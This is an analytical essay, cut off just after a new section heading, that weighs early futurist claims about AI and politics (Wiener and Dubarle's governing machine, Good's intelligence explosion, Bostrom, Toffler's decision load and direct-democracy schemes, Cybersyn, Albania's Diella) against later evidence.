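# Political Consequences of Advanced AI: Early Futurist Accounts and What Became of Their Claims

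## The writers, their terms and how their claims can be judged

From the late 1940s onwards, a few scientists, journalists and philosophers tried to work out how thinking machines, and fast technological change more generally, would affect politics. They wanted to know who would govern, whether elected parliaments could keep up, and whether power would spread through society or collect in a few hands. The most influential accounts come from Norbert Wiener, Alvin and Heidi Toffler, Eric Drexler, Nick Bostrom and Jamie Susskind. Wiener was writing when a computer filled a room, and Susskind's first book on the subject came out in 2018, so a good part of the future they wrote about is now in the past. Readers can compare their claims with what happened, though this is less simple than marking each prediction right or wrong.

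### The writers

Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the Second World War he worked on the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns at where a plane would be. This led him to the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which he named cybernetics. He presented the field to scientists in *Cybernetics* (1948). Two years later he wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* for readers without mathematical training, and it covers society and government at far greater length.

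Alvin Toffler (1928–2016) was a newspaper labour reporter and, by his own firm's account, spent five years as a welder in the Midwest to study mass production. The Los Angeles Times repeated that account in *Alvin Toffler, author of 1970 bestseller ‘Future Shock,’ dies at 87* (2016). In *Future Shock* (1970) he warned a mass readership that change and information would soon come fast enough to overwhelm people. *The Third Wave* followed in 1980. His wife Heidi did much of the research and editing for *Future Shock*, as the Los Angeles Times acknowledged in *She saw the world to come* (2019), but her credit came slowly. According to Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2019), she received a dedication in *Future Shock*, thanks for her editing in *The Third Wave*, and the title of co-author in the preface to *Powershift* (1990), before her name appeared on the cover of *War and Anti-War* in 1993.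 "I don't know where her brain ends and mine begins," Alvin said in 2006. The claims he published under his name alone are therefore partly hers, though nobody can now determine how much she contributed.

Drexler, an American engineer who trained at MIT, also wrote for the general public. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology, in the original sense of machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected advanced AI to arrive alongside it, and he devoted part of the book to what governments might do with both.

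Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. He first wrote journal papers for specialists in futures studies, such as *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). His book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a much larger audience. Miles Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* and judged it much clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

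Jamie Susskind is a London barrister and political theorist who wrote *Future Politics* (2018) and *The Digital Republic* (2022) for general readers. He practises in data and online-safety law and acts for the British data protection regulator in litigation over the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, according to his chambers' profile, 11KBW's *Jamie Susskind*. Bostrom writes about machines that outstrip humanity, whereas Susskind said his book dealt with the period before, when particular people still control the machines. He told the Carnegie Council that AI overlords might come in due course (*Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind*, 2018).

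Two other Susskinds, Richard and his son Daniel, also write about technology, but they focus on jobs and expertise, while Jamie focuses on power. Richard, whose earlier books were about the legal profession, wrote *The Future of the Professions* with Daniel, according to Stanford Law School's *CodeX Book Club, Chapter 10* (2016). Daniel, an economist, later wrote *A World Without Work* (2020), which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Daniel Susskind* lists among his books.

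### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence means a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains that matter. Bostrom's 1998 definition is similar. It requires an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in almost every field, and he counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields as well as creativity in science. A chess program does not meet this definition, however strong it is. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community, because he does not consider them intellects and because one brain does many things better, such as holding a live conversation.

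I. J. Good had the idea three decades earlier under another name. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, and in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he argued in three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
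3. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage often omit the condition.

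Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. His definition compares the machine with any one person, but whole industries design computers, and a machine could outdo each engineer and still fall short of all of them together. Bostrom's 1998 paper contains a fair reply, although he was making a slightly different point. Developers may be able to copy a skill from one AI to another without training it again, so one capable machine could soon be followed by many.

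The third step has a larger gap, because each improvement may be harder to make than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, progress slows or stops. Good gave no argument on this point. Bostrom added that investment would rise and chips would keep getting faster, but if chips double in speed every eighteen months regardless of what the AI does, their improvement is not feedback from the AI. The argument therefore supports only a conditional claim, that progress accelerates if machines take over the design of machines and the returns do not shrink too quickly. How sharply it accelerates is an empirical question, and many of the political claims depend on the answer, including Bostrom's fear that a single power may come to rule the world.

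### How much technology decides

Technological determinism is the view that technology is the main cause of social change and largely fixes its direction. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a naive version in which technology develops by an internal dynamic and then shapes society with nothing else intervening. Social scientists answered this naive view by arguing that only the surrounding economy and society matter. Winner accepted their argument as a corrective, but taken literally it implies that technical things make no difference, and that once an investigator has found the powerful people behind a machine, there is nothing left to learn from the machine.

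Winner argues instead that an artefact can be political in either of two ways. One is through a design choice that could have been made differently. In the 1970s, disabled people in the United States organised and pointed out that they could not use many buses, buildings and pavements, which shut them out of public life. Winner attributed this more to long neglect than to anyone's intention. The remedy was to redesign the objects, which could be done without giving them up.

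Winner treated the atom bomb differently. He held that a weapon so lethal requires a rigid, centralised chain of command, closed to anything that might make it unpredictable, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. He meant that this was a practical necessity, not a logical one. Redesigning the bomb would not remove it, so the choice that matters is whether to have the bomb at all. He also allowed for a weaker relation, in which a technology suits a certain kind of authority without requiring it. And he distinguished the order inside a technical system from the order of the society around it, so a democracy can own bombs and still try to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading.

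Writers disagree about which side AI falls on. Mathias Risse, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, groups it with roads and other traffic infrastructure and argues that AI can greatly strengthen democracy, but only if people make the right efforts. That view fits face-recognition cameras and news feeds fairly well. It fits less well if only a few companies and states can afford the computing that the strongest systems need, because the technology would then concentrate control in their hands, whatever its designers preferred.

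In his early work, Bostrom believed superintelligence was inevitable, but he was not a naive determinist. He argued in 1998 that every step towards it brings profit or military advantage, that the path has no natural stopping point, and that people would probably build it even with no guarantee of safety. Because this account rests on human rivalry and appetite, a treaty that held would be evidence against it, though not against the belief that technology advances by an inner dynamic of its own.

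### Four kinds of claim

A futurist book may contain a diagnosis of the present, a causal mechanism, a forecast and a proposal, often within a few pages. Different evidence is relevant to each.

A diagnosis is a claim about what is already happening when the author writes. Susskind began with a diagnosis when he told the Carnegie Council that digital systems were growing more capable, that they were merging into buildings, appliances and clothes, and that more and more of life was being recorded as data. Surveys, sales figures and technical benchmarks from the period are enough to test these claims. He also said that human eyes never see 72 percent of résumés, a figure that can likewise be checked for 2018.

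A mechanism explains why one thing should cause another, as in Toffler's idea that a growing load of decisions forces governments to widen democracy. Evidence for a mechanism comes from cases where the supposed cause was present, preferably compared with cases where it was absent. Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester is a small example. The machine cost more than $50,000 and made sense only for very large growers. In California the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The machine's price and the scale it required link it to the concentration of the industry. But this is a single case without a comparison, and Winner traced part of the outcome to decades of university research that favoured big agricultural businesses.

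Forecasts need a date and a definition, and Good supplied both. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. None did. The miss counts against his sense of timing and hardly at all against his mechanism, since no machine of 2000 came near the starting condition. His guesses about construction did much better: he expected a very large artificial neural network, at home in ordinary language and educated partly by positive and negative reinforcement. (He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons.)

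A forecast in Bostrom's 1998 paper came true, although part of the reasoning around it failed. He put the computing capacity of the brain between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The low figure came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had scaled up from the human retina. Bostrom calculated the high figure by multiplying the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, the signals per second and the bits per signal. In December 1997 the fastest computer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the low figure in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the high one in 2018.

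For the software, however, Bostrom looked to neuroscience. He thought that backpropagation, then the usual way of training neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train the largest models. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had only outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought it less than 50% likely. A single outcome cannot refute such a probability, so readers can test it only against the forecaster's record over many questions.

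Other authors decline to forecast at all. Toffler offered *Future Shock* as "first approximations of the new realities", according to GBH's *Future Shock Author Alvin Toffler Dies at 87* (2016). A 2018 review of *Future Politics* on a popular science blog reports that Susskind admits what he says will almost certainly be wrong, but thinks the possible consequences are worth examining anyway. This position is reasonable, but authors who disclaim responsibility for their wrong predictions have a weak claim to credit for the right ones. The South China Morning Post, in *Future Shock author Alvin Toffler, who foresaw digital age’s disruptions, dies*, credited Toffler with predicting email and information overload and faulted him for predicting underwater cities and endlessly rising prosperity. GBH also quotes the radio reporter Martin Kaste, who observed in 2010 that accelerating change did not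 seem to be driving people crazy. This is a more serious objection than the underwater cities because it challenges the mechanism the book describes.

We can judge a proposal by what happened where somebody tried it, but an untried proposal has neither worked nor failed. Warnings are harder to judge. Susskind warns that if societies leave digital technology to the market alone, they should not be surprised when the results are bad for democracy. If governments listen and the harm never comes, his advice would look good even though his forecast would look false.

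Writers can also reverse a proposal while still believing in the mechanism behind it, as Good seems to have done with the intelligence explosion. He opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's long-time assistant, Good wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

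As of December 2026, several of the premises have come true. The leading AI systems are very large neural networks that handle ordinary language easily and learn partly from reward, much as Good guessed. They write software, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and do part of the work of building their successors. The feedback Good described has therefore begun, though people still direct it. Susskind's "increasingly capable systems" are in daily use around the world. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has not arrived, because although the systems outdo experts at many tasks, none is much better than the best people in practically every field.

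## Wiener and Dubarle on machines that govern

On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* ran a long article by Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987) on Wiener's *Cybernetics*, under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner", or "Towards the governing machine". Dubarle was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic. He later became dean of philosophy at the Institut Catholique in Paris, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. The book had been out for less than ten weeks, and only in English. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the article among the first responses to the book in the general press. France had a head start because the Paris publisher Hermann had persuaded Wiener to write the book and published it jointly with MIT's press.

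### Dubarle's machine

Dubarle began with machines that engineers had built or were planning: devices to read print aloud to the blind, search libraries, aim anti-aircraft guns, run a postal cheque office and play chess. Each gathered data on a set problem and turned it into a decision or a piece of knowledge. He then asked whether a machine could do the same for a whole society. It would collect information, for instance on production and markets, and calculate how things would most probably turn out, given the average psychology of the population and the measures open to a government at that moment. He could even imagine a state apparatus that covered every political decision, in one country or for the entire planet.

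Dubarle had two reasons for thinking a governing machine possible in principle. Human affairs can be predicted only as probabilities, but the same is true of the path of a pilot who knows he is under fire, and gun predictors still work. And since engineers could conceive of a machine that played chess better than an average player, he thought a machine could also find the most favourable decision, at least within limits. To join prediction to choice, Dubarle borrowed from the game theory founded by the mathematician John von Neumann, which covers any situation where each player's result also depends on the moves of the others, such as a market or an election. Dubarle conceded that government was a game with many players and incomplete rules. Still, he argued, a state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every field and the only one coordinating all the separate decisions. Its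 moves in the game would be enough to force anyone else, "without outside violence", to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a factory owner would earn 10 by ignoring the plan and 6 by following it. A ministry that controls coal and credit, and can foresee what the owner will do, arranges supplies so that ignoring the plan would cost the owner 50. The owner now follows the plan without any police involvement.

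But the ministry needed control of the coal as well as foresight, and better calculation supplies only foresight. A brilliant player who does not control the stakes may gain nothing, as the game of matching pennies shows. One player wins if two coins show the same face, and the other wins if they differ. Anyone who tosses the coin breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who has a computer and knows about the tossing. So the dilemma Dubarle described depends on the state's position as sole coordinator at least as much as on its shrewdness. A government that already runs the economy would gain far more from the machine than one that does not.

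Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, "perhaps fortunately". One obstacle was the volume of information, but he took more seriously the problem that the rules of human games change while people play them, partly because of how the players react to the latest results. His example was the previous month's American presidential election, which Harry Truman won after the Gallup poll had pointed to his defeat.

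Dubarle saw only two ways to make prediction stable. Either most players stay unaware of what is going on, and skilled players exploit this and may even try to paralyse public awareness, or most players willingly leave decisions to a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. He feared that the machine would work on a population that somebody had first made docile. He described a world state in which deliberate injustice would be the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness" of the masses. He called the all-powerful sovereign in Hobbes's *Leviathan* a pleasant joke by comparison.

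Dubarle's hopes were more limited. He thought politicians and the usual political institutions were already obviously inadequate, and that a machine might make up for this, for good or ill. His one practical proposal was to add some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher to the teams creating cybernetics.

Triclot argues that Dubarle missed the idea that defines the modern computer, a single machine that can carry out any procedure given the right program. Dubarle imagined something closer to a gigantic punched-card office. This matched French engineering at the time, when Louis Couffignal was designing a calculator modeled on a room full of clerks. That project failed in 1952. Dubarle soon became less excited about the idea of governing by machine. In the journal Esprit in September 1950, he wrote that the resources for scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist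 and that there was time to think about it.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, called Dubarle's review "very penetrating" and reprinted its political part in English. Most English readers know Dubarle from this extract, but the translation changes his meaning in several places. Pièces et main d'œuvre, the activist group behind *Règne machinal* (2021), has reposted the French text, in which the machine weighs the measures a government could take. In the English these become "quantities which it is possible to measure", which loses the reference to policy. Dubarle calls the state the most *avisé* player, meaning shrewd or well-advised, which the English renders as "best-informed". He blamed the heads and habitual institutions of politics, but the translation has him blame "the brain". His sarcastic nod to lovers of the *meilleur des mondes*, the French title of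 Huxley's *Brave New World*, becomes a puzzling remark about "the best of worlds".

Wiener placed the extract in a discussion of chess machines. The engineer Claude Shannon had suggested that a chess program might be a first step towards a machine for evaluating military situations, and Wiener insisted that Shannon meant this seriously. He described Dubarle's machine as the chess player "grown up and encased in a suit of armor".

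In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener answered that the machine would not take control of humanity by itself, because it was far too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. The danger he saw was that a person or a group might use such machines, helpless in themselves, to tighten their control over everyone else. Political leaders might also do this without the machine, governing by techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if a machine had conceived them.

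Wiener argued that the machine's great weakness, which "saves us so far" from domination by it, was that it could not yet take account of the vast range of probability in human life. He explained this in terms of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. As entropy rises in a closed system, differences even out until its parts resemble one another. In his view, a machine could dominate only a society near that end state, where individuals no longer differed in any way that mattered.

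This goes too far, because people can differ a great deal and still be predictable as a group. Life insurers know roughly how many people will die next year without knowing which ones. If a forecaster's errors about individuals have a standard deviation of σ and are independent of one another, the error in the average over *n* people has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, which is a hundredth of σ for 10,000 people.

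People's influence on one another makes a population harder to predict. If the error about each person has standard deviation σ, and the errors about any two people have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average error across *n* people is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*) times σ, which never falls below σ√ρ however many people the forecaster studies. With a correlation of only 0.04, it stays at about a fifth of σ for both a town and a continent. Voters who change their minds together after the same news produce this kind of error. Dubarle's objection about shifting rules is therefore stronger than the one Wiener put in its place. Wiener had made a related point in *Cybernetics*, complaining that social statistics come in very short runs. An economist can learn little about the steel industry after the Bessemer process, for instance, from figures that predate it.

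In the third step of his reply, Wiener argued that something like the governing machine already existed. Government agencies were applying game theory to war, economic conflict and propaganda. He saw strong signs that the Russians were studying it too, and thought they had added the psychological limits of the players, especially how easily they tire. He found "a mechanistic technique" on both sides of the Cold War, suited to a machine-like group of policymakers. (His remark that developments of the 1950s had already borne out the importance of game theory must have been added in the revision.) Later in the chapter he extended the idea to bureaus, armies and corporations, where people serve as "cogs and levers and rods", and he thought it mattered little that such a machine was made of flesh and blood.

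Wiener ended by arguing that people remain responsible for decisions they hand to a machine without examining the principles on which it works, whether or not it can learn. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will take its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn will not necessarily decide as its owners would have. Wiener had explained earlier that designers can fix some rules and leave other behaviour as a preference that learning can change. If they leave the rules of chess open to learning, the machine may drift without notice into a different task.

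In the revised edition, Wiener reported that after two large meetings with business managers he was less pessimistic about automation and unemployment than when the first edition appeared. He offered no such reassurance in the pages on government.

### Cybersyn

*Allende, la informática y la revolución* (Riviere, 2010), an article on computing in Salvador Allende's Chile, opens with Dubarle's dream. The link to Dubarle is Riviere's own. The Chilean project took its ideas from Wiener's field, cybernetics, through Stafford Beer, a British consultant who had applied it to managing companies. Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) gives the fullest account of the project.

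In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Beer for help running the companies that Allende's socialist government was nationalising. Their project, Cybersyn, had four parts. A network of telex machines linked factories to Santiago. A statistics program on a mainframe checked figures such as output, raw materials, energy use and absenteeism, and flagged any outside the expected range. An economic simulator was meant to let officials try out policies in advance. An operations room, with seven swivel chairs facing wall screens, was meant to let them discuss what they saw. Under Beer's rules, a warning went first to the factory and moved up a level only if the factory failed to fix the problem in time.

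Cybersyn was much more modest than Dubarle's machine. Its figures were about factories, and nobody used it to predict what Chileans would think or how they would vote. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike and other opponents of the government joined them, which threatened supplies across the country. Officials used the telex network, which carried some 2,000 messages a day, to learn where there were shortages, which roads were open and which trucks were still running, and they sent goods accordingly. The network helped the government survive the strike as a means of communication. People read the messages and made the decisions without using the simulator or the operations room.

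The room reached the prototype stage around the end of that year, and the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before the whole system had run as planned. Medina takes the designers' democratic aims seriously but shows how far practice fell short of them. Beer wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories, but the engineers who made the models dealt mostly with managers. The same telex lines and software could have served a government that wanted tighter central control. Cybersyn is weak evidence about whether a machine can govern, because no one put it in charge, but it is better evidence for Wiener's view that a machine's effects depend on who controls it.

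### A minister made of software

Dubarle's phrase reappeared in Le Monde in October 1980, in an article by the former civil-service student Lucien Kalfon that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. Kalfon noted that French authorities now had the average citizen on file two hundred times. He argued that governing machines make their owners more efficient but no wiser, because people still choose the questions. He thought officials who hid behind a machine that could not be held to account were giving up freedom.

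In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's public services website, as a minister in charge of public procurement. Rama promised that the software would gradually take over decisions on tenders and that tenders would be free of corruption.

The legal act behind this was much more limited. The Albanian constitution reserves ministerial posts for people eligible to sit in parliament, and the president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. Rama answers for any errors it makes. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

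Software does not take bribes, which is an advantage in a country with a long record of rigged tenders. But people still write the specifications, choose the criteria and enter the data. An official who tailors a specification to one bidder can get the desired winner even if the software applies the criteria correctly. This is the problem Wiener saw in machines that follow their instructions literally. In December 2025, three months after Diella's appointment, a court placed the head of the state agency that had developed it under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

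Other governments have been more cautious about the formal role they give AI. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a national AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, leaving decisions to the human ministers. Germany went further in law but attracted far less notice. Since 2017, its authorities have been able to issue fully automated administrative decisions where a statute allows it and the official would have had no discretion. The authority is responsible for these decisions as it is for any other. Proposals for AI systems that vote or legislate on behalf of citizens raise the separate problem of representation.

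### Forecasting and steering

Wiener wrote that the machine could not *yet* handle the range of human behaviour, so his argument would hold only until machines could. It no longer holds for one kind of prediction, the forecasting of real events. Metaculus is a website that scores people and programs on such forecasts. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

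Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a separate comparison of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 a year earlier. If a point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, as in Metaculus's usual head-to-head scoring, the old lead means that the professionals typically gave about 22 percent more probability than the bots to what happened, and the new lead means about a quarter of one percent more.

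So machines can now weigh the uncertainties of politics and economics about as well as the best human forecasters. This refutes Wiener's claim as he stated it, because nobody had to make society uniform first. But it does not show that anyone could build Dubarle's machine. Matching the best forecasters is a limited achievement if they are often wrong, and it is little evidence of how much of the future can be predicted.

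Forecasters in contests also don't try to change what they predict. They estimate how likely an event is, given what governments and voters are likely to do. A ruler needs to know what would happen under each of many untried policies. For example, a model may learn from past data that towns with more police have more crime, and use this to predict next year's crime quite well, but be useless for deciding how many police to hire. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to economic models, arguing that relationships estimated under an old policy may fail under a new one because people adjust their behaviour when policy changes. Dubarle had seen the same difficulty in 1948, when he wrote that the rules of the game change with the players' reactions.

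Better machines may reduce this problem, for instance by learning from many policy experiments. A government that also controlled information could reduce it further by keeping people from noticing what it was doing. Such public ignorance was the first of Dubarle's two conditions, and governments that watch and censor their citizens come closest to meeting it. In an open society, companies, opposition parties and private citizens can also use forecasting systems, so the state is one well-advised player among many, and the others can anticipate its moves.

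## Toffler's claim that too many decisions force wider democracy

Dubarle imagined a state that could calculate well enough to run a whole society from the centre. Alvin Toffler thought governments were already failing at far simpler tasks, and that this failure would force them to let more people take part in decisions. He made this argument twice, ten years apart, and gave a different reason each time.

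### Anticipatory democracy

Most of *Future Shock* (1970) is about what rapid change does to people, but the futurist Richard Slaughter (2001) thought Toffler's best ideas were in the last four chapters, on remedies. The final chapter is about who sets a society's goals. Toffler complained that American presidents kept leaving this to small groups at the top. Eisenhower appointed a commission in 1960 that included a general, a judge and several college presidents, but its report, *Goals for Americans*, had no effect on policy that Toffler could see. Johnson introduced a budgeting system that compared the costs and benefits of ways to reach a goal, but somebody still had to choose the goal. Nixon wanted Americans to ask what kind of nation they wished to be, but he assigned the question to a technical staff in the White House.

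Toffler proposed "anticipatory democracy", which he later defined as "a process for combining citizen participation with future consciousness". Cities, neighbourhoods, trades and churches would hold "social future assemblies", where ordinary people would say what kind of world they wanted in ten, twenty or thirty years. Members would serve for a few days or weeks, as jurors do, with staff to work out what each goal would cost. The assemblies would only advise elected politicians. Toffler admitted that he knew no sure way to represent everyone equally, but he hoped that television and telephones would help. He described a televised game from the spring of 1969 in which teams played the governments in an imaginary Congo war. About 50,000 high-school students in three American cities took part, and viewers telephoned the teams with advice.

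Toffler expected democracy to spread because of the need for feedback, an idea he took from cybernetics. Nobody can steer a system without learning the effects of their previous decisions. In a society that changes quickly and contains many different groups, planners at the top learn these effects too late, or learn only the economic ones. Groups that planners ignore can also do more damage than before, because a strike in one place now stops work in many others. Toffler concluded that democracy had become "a primal necessity" and was no longer a luxury.

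The argument about strikes is stronger than the one about information. A government can get the information it needs from surveys, sales figures or surveillance without giving people a say, but a group that can stop the trains has something to bargain with. Even then, a government may decide that repression is easier than bargaining.

### The decision load

Toffler made a more ambitious argument in the last two chapters of *The Third Wave* (1980). The title refers to a civilisation built on information, which he believed was replacing industrial society as industry had replaced farming. He thought existing governments could not run it. They worked at the national level, he argued, when many problems were larger or smaller than a nation. Their departments undid one another's work, they moved too slowly, and their voters had become too varied to form lasting majorities.

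His best-known example is the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea captured in 1968. A Pentagon official had rated the risk of its voyage "minimal" when he assessed 76 proposed military missions. He refused to estimate how long he had spent, but an intelligence official told the journalist Trevor Armbrister that the assessor had probably received a book as thick as a mail-order catalogue at nine in the morning, with orders to return it by noon. If so, he had under two and a half minutes for each mission.

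From cases like this, Toffler developed the idea of a decision load: the number, variety, frequency and complexity of the political decisions a society needs in order to run. His theory of history goes as follows:

1. Farming societies change slowly and need few decisions, so a tiny, half-educated elite can make them all.
2. Trade and industry increase the load beyond what this elite can handle, and it has to recruit helpers, first from the middle class.
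3. The load at any moment limits how many newcomers the elite will absorb. When it jumps, excluded groups see an opening and demand equal rights, and the elite gives way a little.
4. The load is now jumping again, so another widening of democracy is due.

Toffler wrote that if this was even roughly right, democracy depended less on culture, class, courage or political will than on the decision load. As long as the load kept growing, democracy was "not a matter of choice but of evolutionary necessity".

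The *Pueblo* case shows where the theory is weakest. Giving each mission half an hour would have taken the Pentagon 38 hours of work, which thirteen officials with security clearance could have done in one morning without any widening of democracy. Toffler himself reported that the staff of the US Congress had grown from 10,700 to 18,400 in a decade. He complained that this merely moved the problem inside Congress, because members now relied on their staff's judgment. That is a fair complaint about representation, but in making it he concedes that an overloaded institution can hire people instead of sharing power. His third step also confuses recruitment into the governing elite with the right to vote, which does not reduce the number of decisions representatives have to make.

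In *All Change*, a review for the Times Literary Supplement, John Naughton (1980) accused Toffler of confusing illustration with proof. In his view, Toffler searched the world's data for facts that agreed with him and never used any to test a hypothesis. Toffler's best reply is in his introduction, where he says that *The Third Wave* is "not an objective forecast" and has no scientific proof behind it. That disclaimer does not protect his claim that complex societies cannot run without wider democracy, because the claim is causal and evidence can count against it.

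The evidence since 1980 is mixed at first and then unfavourable. Many countries in Latin America, East Asia and Eastern Europe became democracies in the following fifteen years, so Toffler's timing was good. But they adopted elected parliaments and parties, institutions he considered finished. Over the same decades, China's economy became much more complex while the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power. The Party coped by recruiting engineers and economists and leaving many decisions to provinces and firms. *Direct democracy and AI as a way to revitalize the health of the federal state* (Roskoshnyi, 2024) cites V-Dem Institute figures showing that the average person worldwide had no more democracy in 2022 than in 1986, although governments probably had no fewer decisions to make.

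The cases Toffler had in mind also have a rival explanation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that nineteenth-century elites in Western Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could withdraw a promise of better treatment once the threat had passed, but extending the vote made this harder. This argument explains why the newcomers got votes and not just jobs, which the decision load does not explain.

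Naughton also complained that Toffler warned in 1970 about the harm done by change and in 1980 about the harm done by changing too slowly. On politics, at least, Toffler was fairly consistent. He had already demanded new institutions at the end of *Future Shock*, where he acknowledged that he was asking for revolutionary changes to moderate change.

### Three principles for a new constitution

Toffler's diagnosis led him to three principles, which he called minority power, semi-direct democracy and decision division. He said he did not "unhesitatingly" favour the particular schemes he offered under them.

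Toffler's idea of minority power starts from the observation that a ballot counts how many people want something but not how badly they want it or what they would give up for it. He wanted votes that revealed possible trades, such as a concession on abortion in return for one on defence spending. He suggested temporary parties and "ambassadors" between a country's minorities. He also liked cumulative voting, in which each voter has several votes and may give them all to one candidate. If a district elects five members and gives each voter five votes, any group with more than a sixth of the voters can be sure of a seat. The political scientist Theodore Becker, whom Toffler quoted, went further and wanted to choose 50 to 60 percent of Congress by lot. In 1976, non-white people made up about 20 percent of Americans but held 4 percent of House seats.

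Trades between minorities can leave everyone else worse off, a risk that Toffler hardly discussed. Suppose that three groups of equal size share a budget. One project is worth 5 to group A and costs each group 2, and a second project is worth 5 to group B at the same cost. If A and B vote for each other's projects, each gains 5 and pays 4, for a net gain of 1, while group C pays 4 and gets nothing. The three groups together lose 2.

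Semi-direct democracy mixes elected representatives with direct votes. In Toffler's boldest scheme, parliament would debate and draft laws as before, but its members would cast only half the votes on each one. A random sample of citizens would cast the other half electronically from their homes and offices. If 40 percent of the representatives and 70 percent of the sample support a bill, it receives

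½ × 40% + ½ × 70% = 55%

and passes. With equal weights, a bill passes whenever the two percentages add up to more than 100.

Toffler gave no sample size. For a sample of 1,000 from a public in which 70 percent support the bill, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or 2.8 points. Because the sample has only half the votes, it adds an error of about 1.4 points to the total, far too little to reverse a 55 percent result.

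Chance matters more in close votes. Suppose that 40 percent of representatives again support a bill, along with 59 percent of the public. A vote of the whole public would narrowly defeat it, but about one sample in four would pass it by luck. Toffler wanted to keep renewing the sample from day to day. If the government could bring the bill back for five fresh samples, the bill would have a nearly 80 percent chance of passing at least once. A rule that fixed the day in advance and allowed only one attempt would prevent this.

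He also suggested giving the winning side of a referendum a bonus of perhaps 10 or 25 percent of the votes in the legislature. If the bonus were added to the members' own votes, that side would need the support of only 45 percent of members with the smaller bonus, or 37.5 percent with the larger one.

Toffler answered the old objection that the public is too emotional by saying that the law could require a cooling-off period or a second vote. As an example of how to inform voters, he cited the Swedish government, which in the mid-1970s invited anyone who took a ten-hour course on energy to make recommendations on national policy. The government hoped for 10,000 people, and 70,000 to 80,000 took part.

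Decision division means moving decisions to the level that can handle them. Toffler wanted international bodies to deal with multinational companies, currencies and the oceans, and regions and towns to take over much of what national governments did. He expected the spread of cable and computers to encourage this shift, a claim he developed in *Powershift*. But he thought local government was often more corrupt than national government and capable of "quite vicious localist tyrannies".

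Of the three principles, only decision division clearly reduces the decision load. Under the half-vote scheme, legislators would still study every bill, and a thousand other people would study it too. If parliament passed 200 laws a year and each member of the sample spent an hour on each, the scheme would add 200,000 hours of work without settling any more questions. Switzerland, which has the most experience of direct democracy, put eleven federal questions to its voters in 2022. Roskoshnyi, who takes up Toffler's vision and wants to combine direct democracy with AI, argues that such votes restrain lobbying and let people veto laws they dislike. These are good reasons to hold the votes, but they concern the quality and legitimacy of decisions rather than the workload of ministries.

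### What governments and towns tried

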